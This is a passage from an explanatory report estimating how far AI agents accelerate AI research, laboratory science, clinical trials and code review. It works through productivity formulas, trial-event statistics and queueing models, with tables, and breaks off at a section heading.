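output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding. With β at one half and other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

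This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. That could easily be wrong, but Kwa found that the result hardly depends on it:

| Elasticity | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
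| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The reason is the shift in working hours described earlier. If researchers now spend less time coding, eight times as much code means coding has become at least 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they spend more time coding, a much smaller speedup produces the same amount.

At an elasticity of zero, where each unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work, code output could not even triple. Instant coding would free half the day for the other work, so both that work and code output could at most double. So either research at Anthropic isn't subject to a limit as strict as Amdahl's law, or much of the additional code isn't the kind that research needs.

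The share of time spent coding matters much more than the elasticity. Kwa set this share at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With a share of 30%, total output would rise by a factor of only 1.9, and with 70%, by a factor of 4.3.

### When more code isn't more research

Agents may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (between 1.22 and 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and total output rises about 2.1-fold.

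Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones.

Code that works but has little value is harder to account for. When an agent can do a task 25 times as fast as a person, the task is worth doing even if it would be only a twenty-fifth as valuable per hour if a person did it. Kwa gives examples from METR that nobody would have done by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project, or a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check.

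In the worst case, one-eighth of today's code is what researchers would have written anyway, and the rest is worth a tenth as much per line. The eightfold increase is then equivalent to 1.7 times as much of the old code, and total output rises by just 30%. Kwa considers such an extreme case unlikely. His model also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, total output would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. His overall estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

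Merged code also has to pass review, which has become a limit of its own at Anthropic.

Research speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments still need chips. With Greenblatt's exponents and no additional compute, a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The correction for wordiness lowers this to about 1.5. To double the pace, researchers would have to increase their output 3.5-fold.

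| Increase in researchers' output | Speedup with no additional compute |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (most of the new code barely useful) | 1.16 |
| 2.1 times (corrected for wordiness) | 1.50 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 |
| 2.83 times (all code equally useful) | 1.77 |
| 3.5 times | 2 |

### Do the two estimates fit together?

It is tempting to see Kwa's 1.77 as confirming METR's 1.9, but they measure different things. Greenblatt's formula describes progress in software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. METR's index measures how good the models are, which also depends on how much compute goes into training them. If growth in training compute hasn't accelerated, software must have improved more than twice as fast for the total to double. Call the old contributions of software and training compute *s* and *t*. Software then has to improve

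2 + *t*/*s*

times as fast. That is 2.5 if software used to contribute twice as much as training compute, and 3 if they contributed equally. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the estimate is likewise about 2.5 to 3.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, then calculates how much more productive researchers would have to be to produce the software speedup. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and compute doesn't grow faster than before, the required productivity multiplier is the square of the software speedup. The table also shows results for Greenblatt's exponents and for Tadepalli's assumption that compute grows as much as labor.

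| Software improves | Labor needed, equal exponents | Labor needed, Greenblatt's exponents | Labor needed if compute grows as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times as fast | 9 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

Cotra's estimate for today is higher, at about ten times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. Kwa's figure of 2.5 to 2.8 for the second quarter matches only the last column.

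The difference could mean that agents became much more useful between spring and autumn, that they help a lot with work other than coding, that Anthropic ran far more experiments, as Tadepalli argues, or that the index exaggerates the acceleration. These explanations have different implications for what limits further progress. If researchers already work ten times as fast and progress has only doubled, experiments and training are holding progress back a great deal. If researchers work three times as fast and compute has kept up with them, Anthropic has mostly avoided that limit so far by spending more.

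### When research waits for a big training run

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides a different type of evidence, OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since then, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier.

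The contrast is partly due to slow earlier progress on loss, which barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models still improved a lot in those years, mainly through training after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

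The forum user gw thinks the sudden change has a mundane explanation (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and used computing power it already had.

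Suppose researchers find one improvement per month for two years, but no successful large training run uses any of them until the end. There appears to be no progress for two years and then 24 improvements in a single model, even though the researchers worked at the same pace throughout.

This seems at least as plausible as a sevenfold acceleration of research. The capability indexes don't show a similar break in OpenAI's progress. METR has suggested that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note. The shape of the curve may also be partly an artifact, since the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

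The next few models should help distinguish between the explanations. The loss should soon fall more slowly if OpenAI was mostly catching up, once it has used up its stored ideas and spare computing power, but should keep falling quickly if agents are producing new ideas much faster. Anthropic has also published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer cautions that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so even a long series of loss measurements would show only part of the pace of progress.

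### When neither time nor compute is the problem

Agents sometimes fail to get a useful result even when they have enough time and computing power. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents left some of their computing power unused, and the researchers judged that more time would not have changed the outcome.

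Two questions are a small sample, and models have improved since July. But Anthropic described a similar pattern in its own work in an April statement, quoted by Kwa, which said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

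Poor judgment also adds to a project's waiting time. Suppose a researcher needs four well-chosen experiments, one after another, to settle a question, and each takes a week to run. An agent that writes the code instantly but chooses badly half the time needs about eight weeks. Choosing well every time would save four of them. Faster coding would save no time, and more chips would help only if the agent could run several candidate experiments at once.

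## How far can laboratory experiments and clinical trials be shortened?

AI companies can often finish experiments sooner by buying more chips, but biologists usually can't buy anything that makes cells divide faster. Biologists often describe their work as a cycle of four steps, each with a different mix of labor and waiting.

| Step | Work | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Reading, choosing what to try, writing the protocol | Approval for work on animals, people or dangerous microbes |
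| Build | Pipetting, mixing, assembling DNA | Deliveries, chemical reactions, growth of cells |
| Test | Loading instruments, taking measurements | Incubation, queues for instruments, time for an effect to appear |
| Learn | Analyzing data, deciding what to try next | Few, apart from long computations |

Agents can do most of the work in the design and learning steps, and robots can do much of the manual work in between. The remaining waiting time depends heavily on the organism. *E. coli* bacteria can double every 20 minutes and form visible colonies overnight, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day to double. Mice are pregnant for three weeks and need another six to eight weeks to mature, so an experiment that requires two generations of breeding takes four or five months to set up. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some mouse models of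 disease give a first useful result only after the animals have grown old.

Mathematics has almost none of these waits. A computer can check a proposed solution at negligible cost, often as soon as an agent produces it, so agents can try huge numbers of solutions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. In biology, an agent therefore helps more by choosing the few ideas worth testing than by producing ideas quickly.

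### More experiments or shorter ones?

In a *self-driving laboratory*, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. Such laboratories can save time by shortening each experiment, running more at once, or needing fewer. Two recent projects show how much the total time can vary.

*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes the use of an automated laboratory at the University of Illinois to improve two enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). A language model trained on protein sequences helped pick the first 180 variants of each enzyme. A smaller model then learned from the measurements and proposed about 90 new variants per round. In four rounds over four weeks, one enzyme's activity rose 16-fold and the other's rose 26-fold.

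In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published result.

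| | Illinois enzymes | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 6 |
| Total time | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| Average time per round | 7 days | about 30 days |
| Variants or mixtures tested | 446 and 448 | 29,527 |
| Average per round | about 110 per enzyme | about 4,900 |

The Ginkgo laboratory ran far more tests, but each of its rounds took about four times as long. The chemistry doesn't explain the longer rounds, because most of the mixtures needed 20 hours in an incubator, and six incubations add up to five days, or about 3% of the project's six months. If the robots and GPT-5 had worked instantly, the project would still have taken those five days, or longer if the incubators couldn't hold every plate in a round at once.

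Some of the time went on work by people. Between rounds, Ginkgo's staff fixed problems with chemicals that clogged or settled, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, redesigned the DNA and improved the cell extract. The laboratory also had other users, and when it was busy some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. The last three rounds took only two months, which cut the time per round from about 40 days to about 20 with no change in the usual incubation. This suggests that much of the remaining time is also avoidable. The lower cost can't all be credited to GPT-5, because the biggest improvement came when it got the better DNA and extract, internet access and the paper describing the previous record, all at once.

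The Illinois laboratory was fast partly because its researchers had removed waits before they started. Normally, a team waits while each new variant is sequenced to confirm that it contains the intended mutation. Singh and colleagues developed a method of introducing mutations that was about 95% accurate in spot checks, and skipped sequencing during the project. As a result, perhaps one variant in 20 didn't match the sequence the model had for it. They also built each new variant by adding one mutation to an earlier one, so they could mostly reuse the short pieces of DNA they already had instead of ordering new ones.

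Using the model to choose which variants to test also saved time. Of the 90 triple mutants selected using the model, 82% clearly beat the best single mutant. The researchers also tried the obvious next step after the second round, which was to add a third mutation to the best double mutant, but only 11% of those 36 variants clearly beat the best single mutant. Following that plan would probably have added at least one more round, which takes a week in this laboratory.

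### When a laboratory never stops measuring

Robots can also keep an instrument from standing idle. In a flow reactor, chemicals react while they move through a narrow channel. Older self-driving laboratories waited for the output to settle before measuring it. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction meant waiting 20 to 30 minutes for a single measurement. His group now varies the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that, in a test on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, this method produced at least ten times as much data in the same time.

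The reaction takes as long as before, but a ten-second reaction now yields 20 readings, one every half second. Neighboring readings are probably so similar that the software learns much less from them than it would from 20 separate experiments. Even so, after training on this data, the software identified the best candidates on its first try, so the laboratory needed fewer rounds.

Across the field, software that chooses experiments reaches a given result with a median of six times fewer experiments than a simpler strategy, according to Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*. They define this *acceleration factor* as

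acceleration factor = experiments needed by the simpler strategy / experiments needed by the software

The simpler strategy is usually to pick experiments at random. Competent chemists don't do that, so the gain over a person is probably smaller. Most of the comparisons also replay old data instead of running new experiments. A newer test, described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), did the same with an AI agent. The agent found the best recipe for a dye at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order.

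Reducing the number of experiments saves the most time when equipment is scarce, so an acceleration factor of six doesn't always make a project six times as fast. Suppose a random search needs 60 one-day experiments and the software needs ten, choosing each after seeing the last result. With one reactor, the random search takes 60 days and the software takes ten. With 60 reactors, the random search takes one day because its experiments don't depend on one another, but the software still takes ten days unless it chooses several experiments per round.

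Even a laboratory that runs around the clock sometimes has to wait for people. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, goes through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams, the work stops until a graduate student gets the alert and tries to fix it remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Faster experiments can also move the wait to a later step. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported making dozens of new materials within days, but outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new, and the correction to the paper came more than two years later.

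The startup Capable has gone furthest in shortening the whole cycle. It announced that it can get from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that only one of its platform's six modules is the AI that designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. These measures mostly reduce waiting in queues and for approvals. A day is long enough to see whether a drug reaches a mouse's blood, but not to see whether it stops a disease that develops over months.

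### Where do the years go between an idea and an approved drug?

A new drug takes about 14 years on average to get from the first idea to the pharmacy, and eight to ten of those years come after the first person has taken it. Testing in people usually has three phases. Phase I looks for a safe dose in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in perhaps a few hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

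| Stage | Typical time | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a drug, testing it in animals | 4 to 6 years | Synthesis, growth of cells, breeding and dosing of animals |
| Permission for the first human test | 30 days in the US | Legal waiting period |
| Starting up hospitals as trial sites | Weeks to months per site | Contracts, ethics approval, training |
| Enrolling patients | More than 16 months per trial | Enough eligible patients have to turn up and agree |
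| Treatment and follow-up | Days to years | The outcome has to happen |
| Gaps between trials | About 20 months per program | Analysis, decisions, funding, preparing the next trial |
| Regulator's review | 8 or 12 months in the US | Reading, questions, queues |

The enrollment figure is a median for 2025 from the health-data company IQVIA (2026). At that pace, enrolling patients for three trials in a row would take four years. Enrollment and the gaps between trials would together take up well over half of a ten-year program. This is a rough estimate, because Phase I trials are small and often enroll faster, but it shows that much of the time passes before or between the periods when patients are taking the drug.

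The gaps between trials are the easiest of these waits to question. According to Drug Store News, they peaked at 32 months per program in 2022 and were down to 17 months in a report published in 2025. The IQVIA Institute reported the following year that they had grown by three months. Human biology didn't change in those years, so at least 15 of the 32 months weren't biologically necessary. In Clinical Leader's *Part 2. The Comeback*, the trial-software company Medable also says the longest delays come between phases and before the first patient enrolls, though it sells products meant to reduce them.

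Overall, development hasn't become faster. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute figures reported in Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Part of the recent increase comes from a change in the mix of trials. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they are still slower than most and made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling, so the median rose.

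A study of drugs approved from 2014 to 2024 found much the same. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports that the median time from the first human test to insurance coverage was 9.3 years in the US, 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. In all four countries, the trials took more of that time than the regulator or the insurer did. Most of these drugs entered human testing long before capable agents existed, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents help.

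### Why can't a trial end sooner?

Many Phase III trials end when enough patients have had an *event*, such as a heart attack or a death. The aim is to find out whether the drug lowers the *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. At a hazard ratio of 0.7, patients on the drug have events at a rate 30% lower. With two groups of equal size, the statistician David Schoenfeld's formula gives the number of events the trial needs:

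*D* = 4(*a* + *b*)² / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the hazard ratio, *a* is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and *b* is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. For *h* = 0.7, this gives 42/0.127, or about 330 events.

The formula doesn't include the number of patients or the length of the trial. If 3,000 patients start treatment on the same day and 5% of them have an event each year, there are about 150 events a year, so 330 events take about 2.2 years. With 6,000 patients, they take about 1.1 years. Faster analysis can't shorten this period, because the data don't exist until the events happen.

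| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time with 3,000 patients | Patients needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 7 months | 1,750 |
| 0.7 | 330 | 2.2 years | 6,600 |
| 0.8 | 840 | about 6 years | 17,000 |

A more effective drug therefore needs a shorter trial. An agent that designed a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.7 would save more than a year and a half of follow-up, far more than it could save by writing up the results. Enrolling patients at higher risk also shortens a trial. If 10% of them have an event each year instead of 5%, the same 330 events take half as long, but the result may not apply to people at lower risk.

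In practice, patients don't all start on the same day. If a trial enrolls its 3,000 patients evenly over 16 months, the average patient starts eight months in, and the trial reaches 330 events after about 34 months instead of 26. Recruiting twice as many patients in the same 16 months, at twice as many hospitals, shortens the trial to 21 months. But if the company keeps the same hospitals and continues recruiting, it needs about 5,400 patients and shortens the trial by only five months, because patients who join late are followed for little time.

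Enrolling more patients can't replace a longer trial when the question is about a drug's long-term effects. If a drug causes liver damage only after five years of use, a one-year trial won't reveal it, no matter how large it is. A one-year trial also can't show whether a benefit lasts beyond that year. Detecting rare harms, by contrast, requires many patients. If none of 1,500 people taking a drug suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

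### How did COVID-19 vaccines take less than a year?

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much the usual development time can be shortened when money and cooperation are plentiful. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
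| Designing the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch, preparing the trial | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial until its first result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| More follow-up, application and emergency authorization | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the project's 342 days, so doing it instantly would have made the project 0.6% faster. The design took so little time only because researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and the technology behind the vaccine.

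The companies and their government backers saved the most time by paying for each stage before the previous one had succeeded. Moderna started its second trial in May 2020, while the first was still running, and its large trial less than two weeks after publishing early Phase I results. In August the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses before knowing whether the vaccine worked. Some of these investments failed, including Merck's two COVID-19 vaccines, which it dropped in January 2021.

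The large trial was quick because it had 30,000 participants, the virus was spreading fast, and the vaccine worked extremely well. Most drug developers can't reproduce those conditions. At the first analysis, 95 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19, five of them in the vaccinated group. A trial of a drug that prevents a third of heart attacks needs several times as many events to show that the drug works, and those events accumulate more slowly.

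The speed also left questions open. Nobody could know in December 2020 how long protection would last, and protection against infection faded within months. In 2021, after millions of people had received this type of vaccine, doctors recognized that it occasionally causes inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. The rate was about 40 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, so the trial would probably have missed it even if all its participants had been in that group.

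### What has AI shortened so far?

AI has mostly shortened the work around trials. For example, *Five-Agent AI System Demonstrates Significant Timeline Reduction in Trial Design Phases* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that EmulatRx, a system of five agents that helps plan trials, cut the time for checking which hospitals could take part from 8–10 weeks to 4–6 weeks. That saves about a month, or less than 1% of a ten-year program.

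Choosing better hospitals could shorten a trial more than choosing them faster. Suppose agents found sites with so many suitable patients that enrollment took 12 months instead of 16. In the example with 3,000 patients, the average patient would start two months earlier, so the trial would end two months earlier. Saving four months on enrollment shortens the trial by only two because the trial ends once enough events have occurred, and the first patients were already contributing events.

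*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help with statistics, with finalizing the data once a trial has its patients, and with documents for the regulator. He doesn't expect it to solve the harder job of opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with each and finding patients. He seems too pessimistic about the paperwork for contracts and site start-up, which agents could plausibly do now, but right about finding patients, who still have to fall ill, see a doctor and agree to take part.

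Drugs discovered with AI's help have not yet been shown to get through trials faster. Primack and Rychlewski found in September 2026 that very few had moved beyond Phase II, even though investors had put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a fatal lung disease, which had positive Phase IIa results in June 2025, according to Dubach. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. This is long enough to see a change in how much air they can breathe out, but too short to find out whether they live longer. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, was not aiming to start its first trials until late 2026.

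AI could still shorten the wait for a treatment by helping more trials succeed. David Shaywitz and his co-authors compared the effects of improving speed, cost and success rates at each stage of development. He explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that raising the success rate around Phase II had the largest effect. Suppose a company can afford one program at a time, and a failed program takes four years and a successful one ten. If each program has a 30% chance of success, the company can expect an average of 2.3 failures before its first success, so its first drug arrives after about 19 years. If the chance rises to 60% and trials take just as long, the first drug arrives after less than 13 years.

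The IQVIA Institute reports higher success rates among AI-driven programs, which is an early sign of such an improvement. But these programs are few and their developers may have picked easier targets, so the difference could shrink. Shaywitz and his co-authors call the evidence of clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". They think much of the effort has gone into finding molecules, where data are plentiful, rather than predicting which ones will help patients.

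### What would shorten the rest, and at what cost?

To compare the options, take the trial with 3,000 patients enrolled over 16 months, which needs 34 months to reach 330 events. Suppose it also takes six months to prepare, three months to analyze and write up, and 12 months for the regulator to review. Except for the 34 months and the review, these durations are invented.

| Change | Total time | Speedup | Main risk |
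|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 months | 1 | |
| Agents make preparation and analysis instant | 46 | 1.20 | Undetected mistakes |
| Twice as many patients and hospitals | 42 | 1.31 | Less time to see late effects |
| Review in two months | 45 | 1.22 | Less thorough checking |
| An early measurement after six months in 600 patients, instead of events | 30 | 1.83 | The drug may not help patients |
| Instant preparation and analysis, early measurement and fast review | 11 | 5 | All those of the three changes |

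Agents alone achieve a 1.2-fold speedup, even on the generous assumption that hospitals and ethics committees cause no delays. The largest gain comes from changing what counts as evidence.

#### Measuring something that changes earlier

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumor size for survival. It saves time because it can be measured in every patient after weeks or months, whereas only a few patients have the outcome itself each year. Doctors could judge HIV drugs quickly because the amount of virus in the blood is a good predictor of who will become ill.

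Other surrogates have failed badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats more often die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of them increased deaths. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have been shorter, but it would have made the drugs look beneficial.

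Agents could search the data of old trials for better surrogates. But to trust one, researchers need full-length trials of similar drugs that recorded both the surrogate and the final outcome. Even then, the surrogate may not predict the outcome for a drug that works in a new way. Shaywitz argues that biologists often don't understand the relationship between an easily measured proxy and the clinical outcome nearly well enough. More capable AI might improve that understanding, but it would need long-term results to test its predictions.

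#### Replacing some patients or experiments with simulations

Simulation is most useful before a trial, when it can rule out weak molecules or poor doses that would have taken months to test. A wrong prediction does little harm at that point, because the next experiment will usually show the error.

Within a trial, a model can predict how each patient would have done without the drug. If statisticians take these predictions into account, less of the variation between patients looks like chance. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the number of patients needed falls to a share of

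1 − *R*²

where *R* is the correlation between predicted and actual results. At a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer patients, and at 0.8 it needs 64% fewer. This is fairly safe as long as the trial still assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, since a bad model then only saves less.

A company could go further and replace the whole placebo group with simulated patients or records of past ones, which would halve the number of people it has to recruit. But if the patients in the trial were healthier than the simulated or past ones, an ineffective drug would look effective, and a larger trial would only make that false result look more certain.

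#### Changing the trial while it runs

In an *adaptive trial*, researchers look at the data at planned points and follow rules set beforehand, for instance to drop a dose that isn't working or to stop early. They can also continue a Phase II trial directly into Phase III, which removes a gap that often lasts many months. The drawback is that the company must commit to a design before it has had time to study the Phase II results closely.

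Testing for an effect repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. With five tests, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. Researchers therefore require much stronger evidence at the early tests. Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has favored the drug.

The British RECOVERY trial shows how fast this kind of trial can be. It tested several COVID-19 treatments side by side, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and had found by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. That conclusion rested on 1,592 deaths among 6,425 patients, nearly five times as many events as in the example above. The deaths accumulated within three months because the hospitals were full and the trial counted deaths within 28 days. A trial of a slow disease could not have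 produced so many events so quickly, whatever its design.

#### Asking the regulator for less time or less evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a new drug within ten months, or six for drugs with priority, after a two-month check that the application is complete. In 2025 it started a program that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months. Agents can help applicants prepare cleaner applications and help reviewers find inconsistencies in thousands of pages. An instant review would save only about a year of a ten-year development program, though that year comes at the end, when the drug already exists and patients are waiting for it.

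Expedited approval routes haven't reliably shortened the whole path from first human test to insurance coverage. In the study that AJMC describes, US drugs approved between May 2021 and December 2024 took a median of 9.35 years through expedited routes and 9.22 years through the standard route. The two groups contain different drugs, so the comparison doesn't show that expedited routes slowed drugs down, but it suggests that saving a few months in review makes little difference when trials take most of a decade.

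In February 2026 the FDA also decided that one large trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. Dropping the second trial could save years if the company would have waited for the first to finish before starting it. If the company would have run both at the same time, dropping one saves money but doesn't speed up approval, unless both would have recruited from the same limited pool of patients.

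## What happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it?

At companies, a second programmer usually reads a software change before it goes live, a lawyer reads a contract before anyone signs it, and a manager approves a purchase. If agents produce more of this work and the number of reviewers stays the same, each item can wait so long for review that it takes longer overall than it did before.

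### How queues grow

*Little's law* relates the number of items in a queue to the time they take to get through it:

items in the system = arrivals per day × average days in the system

The system includes items waiting for review and items under review. If programmers submit eight changes a day and each takes half a day to get through review, four changes are in the system on average. Little's law holds for any queue that isn't steadily growing or shrinking, whatever order the reviewers work in.

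How long an item takes depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model, one reviewer can handle *μ* changes a day on average, and *λ* changes a day arrive at random. Review times are random too, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. A new change finds an average of *L* changes ahead of it, and the reviewer needs an average of 1/*μ* days for each of those and for the new one. Its time in the system is therefore *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*. By Little's law, *L* = *λW*, and solving for *W* gives

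*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day, this means:

| Changes submitted per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | 100% | keeps growing | about 2 more every day |

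The time rises so steeply because arrivals are uneven. The reviewer can't use a quiet Tuesday to read changes that will arrive on Thursday, and a backlog from one busy day takes a long time to clear when the reviewer has only 5% spare capacity.

Suppose programmers used to submit eight changes a day, and each change took two days to write and half a day to get through review. With agents, writing a change takes 0.2 days, and programmers submit 9.8 changes a day. Each change now takes five days to get through review. Writing is ten times as fast and output is up by 23%, but the total time per change has risen from 2.5 days to 5.2. Amdahl's law can't predict this slowdown because it treats the time spent on the slow part of a project as fixed.

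The same thing happens if agents write longer changes. If each review takes 20% more time, the reviewer can handle only 8.3 changes a day. With eight arriving a day, the average time a change spends waiting and being reviewed rises from half a day to three days.

When the queue gets long, real reviewers can skim, approve changes without reading them or let some through without a review. A company whose agents outpace its reviewers should therefore see longer waits, less careful review or both.

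### What happened at two software companies

Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and compares this to Amdahl's law. It had already described the problem in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, when it released an automated reviewer in March 2026, saying that many changes were being skimmed rather than read closely. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer. A person still has to approve each change.

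Those figures show how many changes get a close look. The best evidence on how long changes wait comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a business-software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a one-year goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged into the shared code per month.

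The company roughly reached that goal after ten months. Each developer submitted an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. With new staff included, the total number of changes was 3.1 times as high, but the number of people reviewing code was only 1.5 times as high. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

Waits got longer at first. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments from a person took at least 63 hours from the first saved code to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, the same figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more and more changes skipped careful review. The table, calculated from the rounded shares He and colleagues report, shows what happened to every 100 changes from before the goal and to the 310 that replaced them.

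| Type of review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The average reviewer therefore commented on about as many changes as before, and nearly all the additional changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. Over the same period, the share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

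The company was a favorable place for the test because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully. But the doubling of output per developer would have overwhelmed the company's reviewers if they had kept reviewing the same share of changes as closely as before.

### Why some studies find faster reviews

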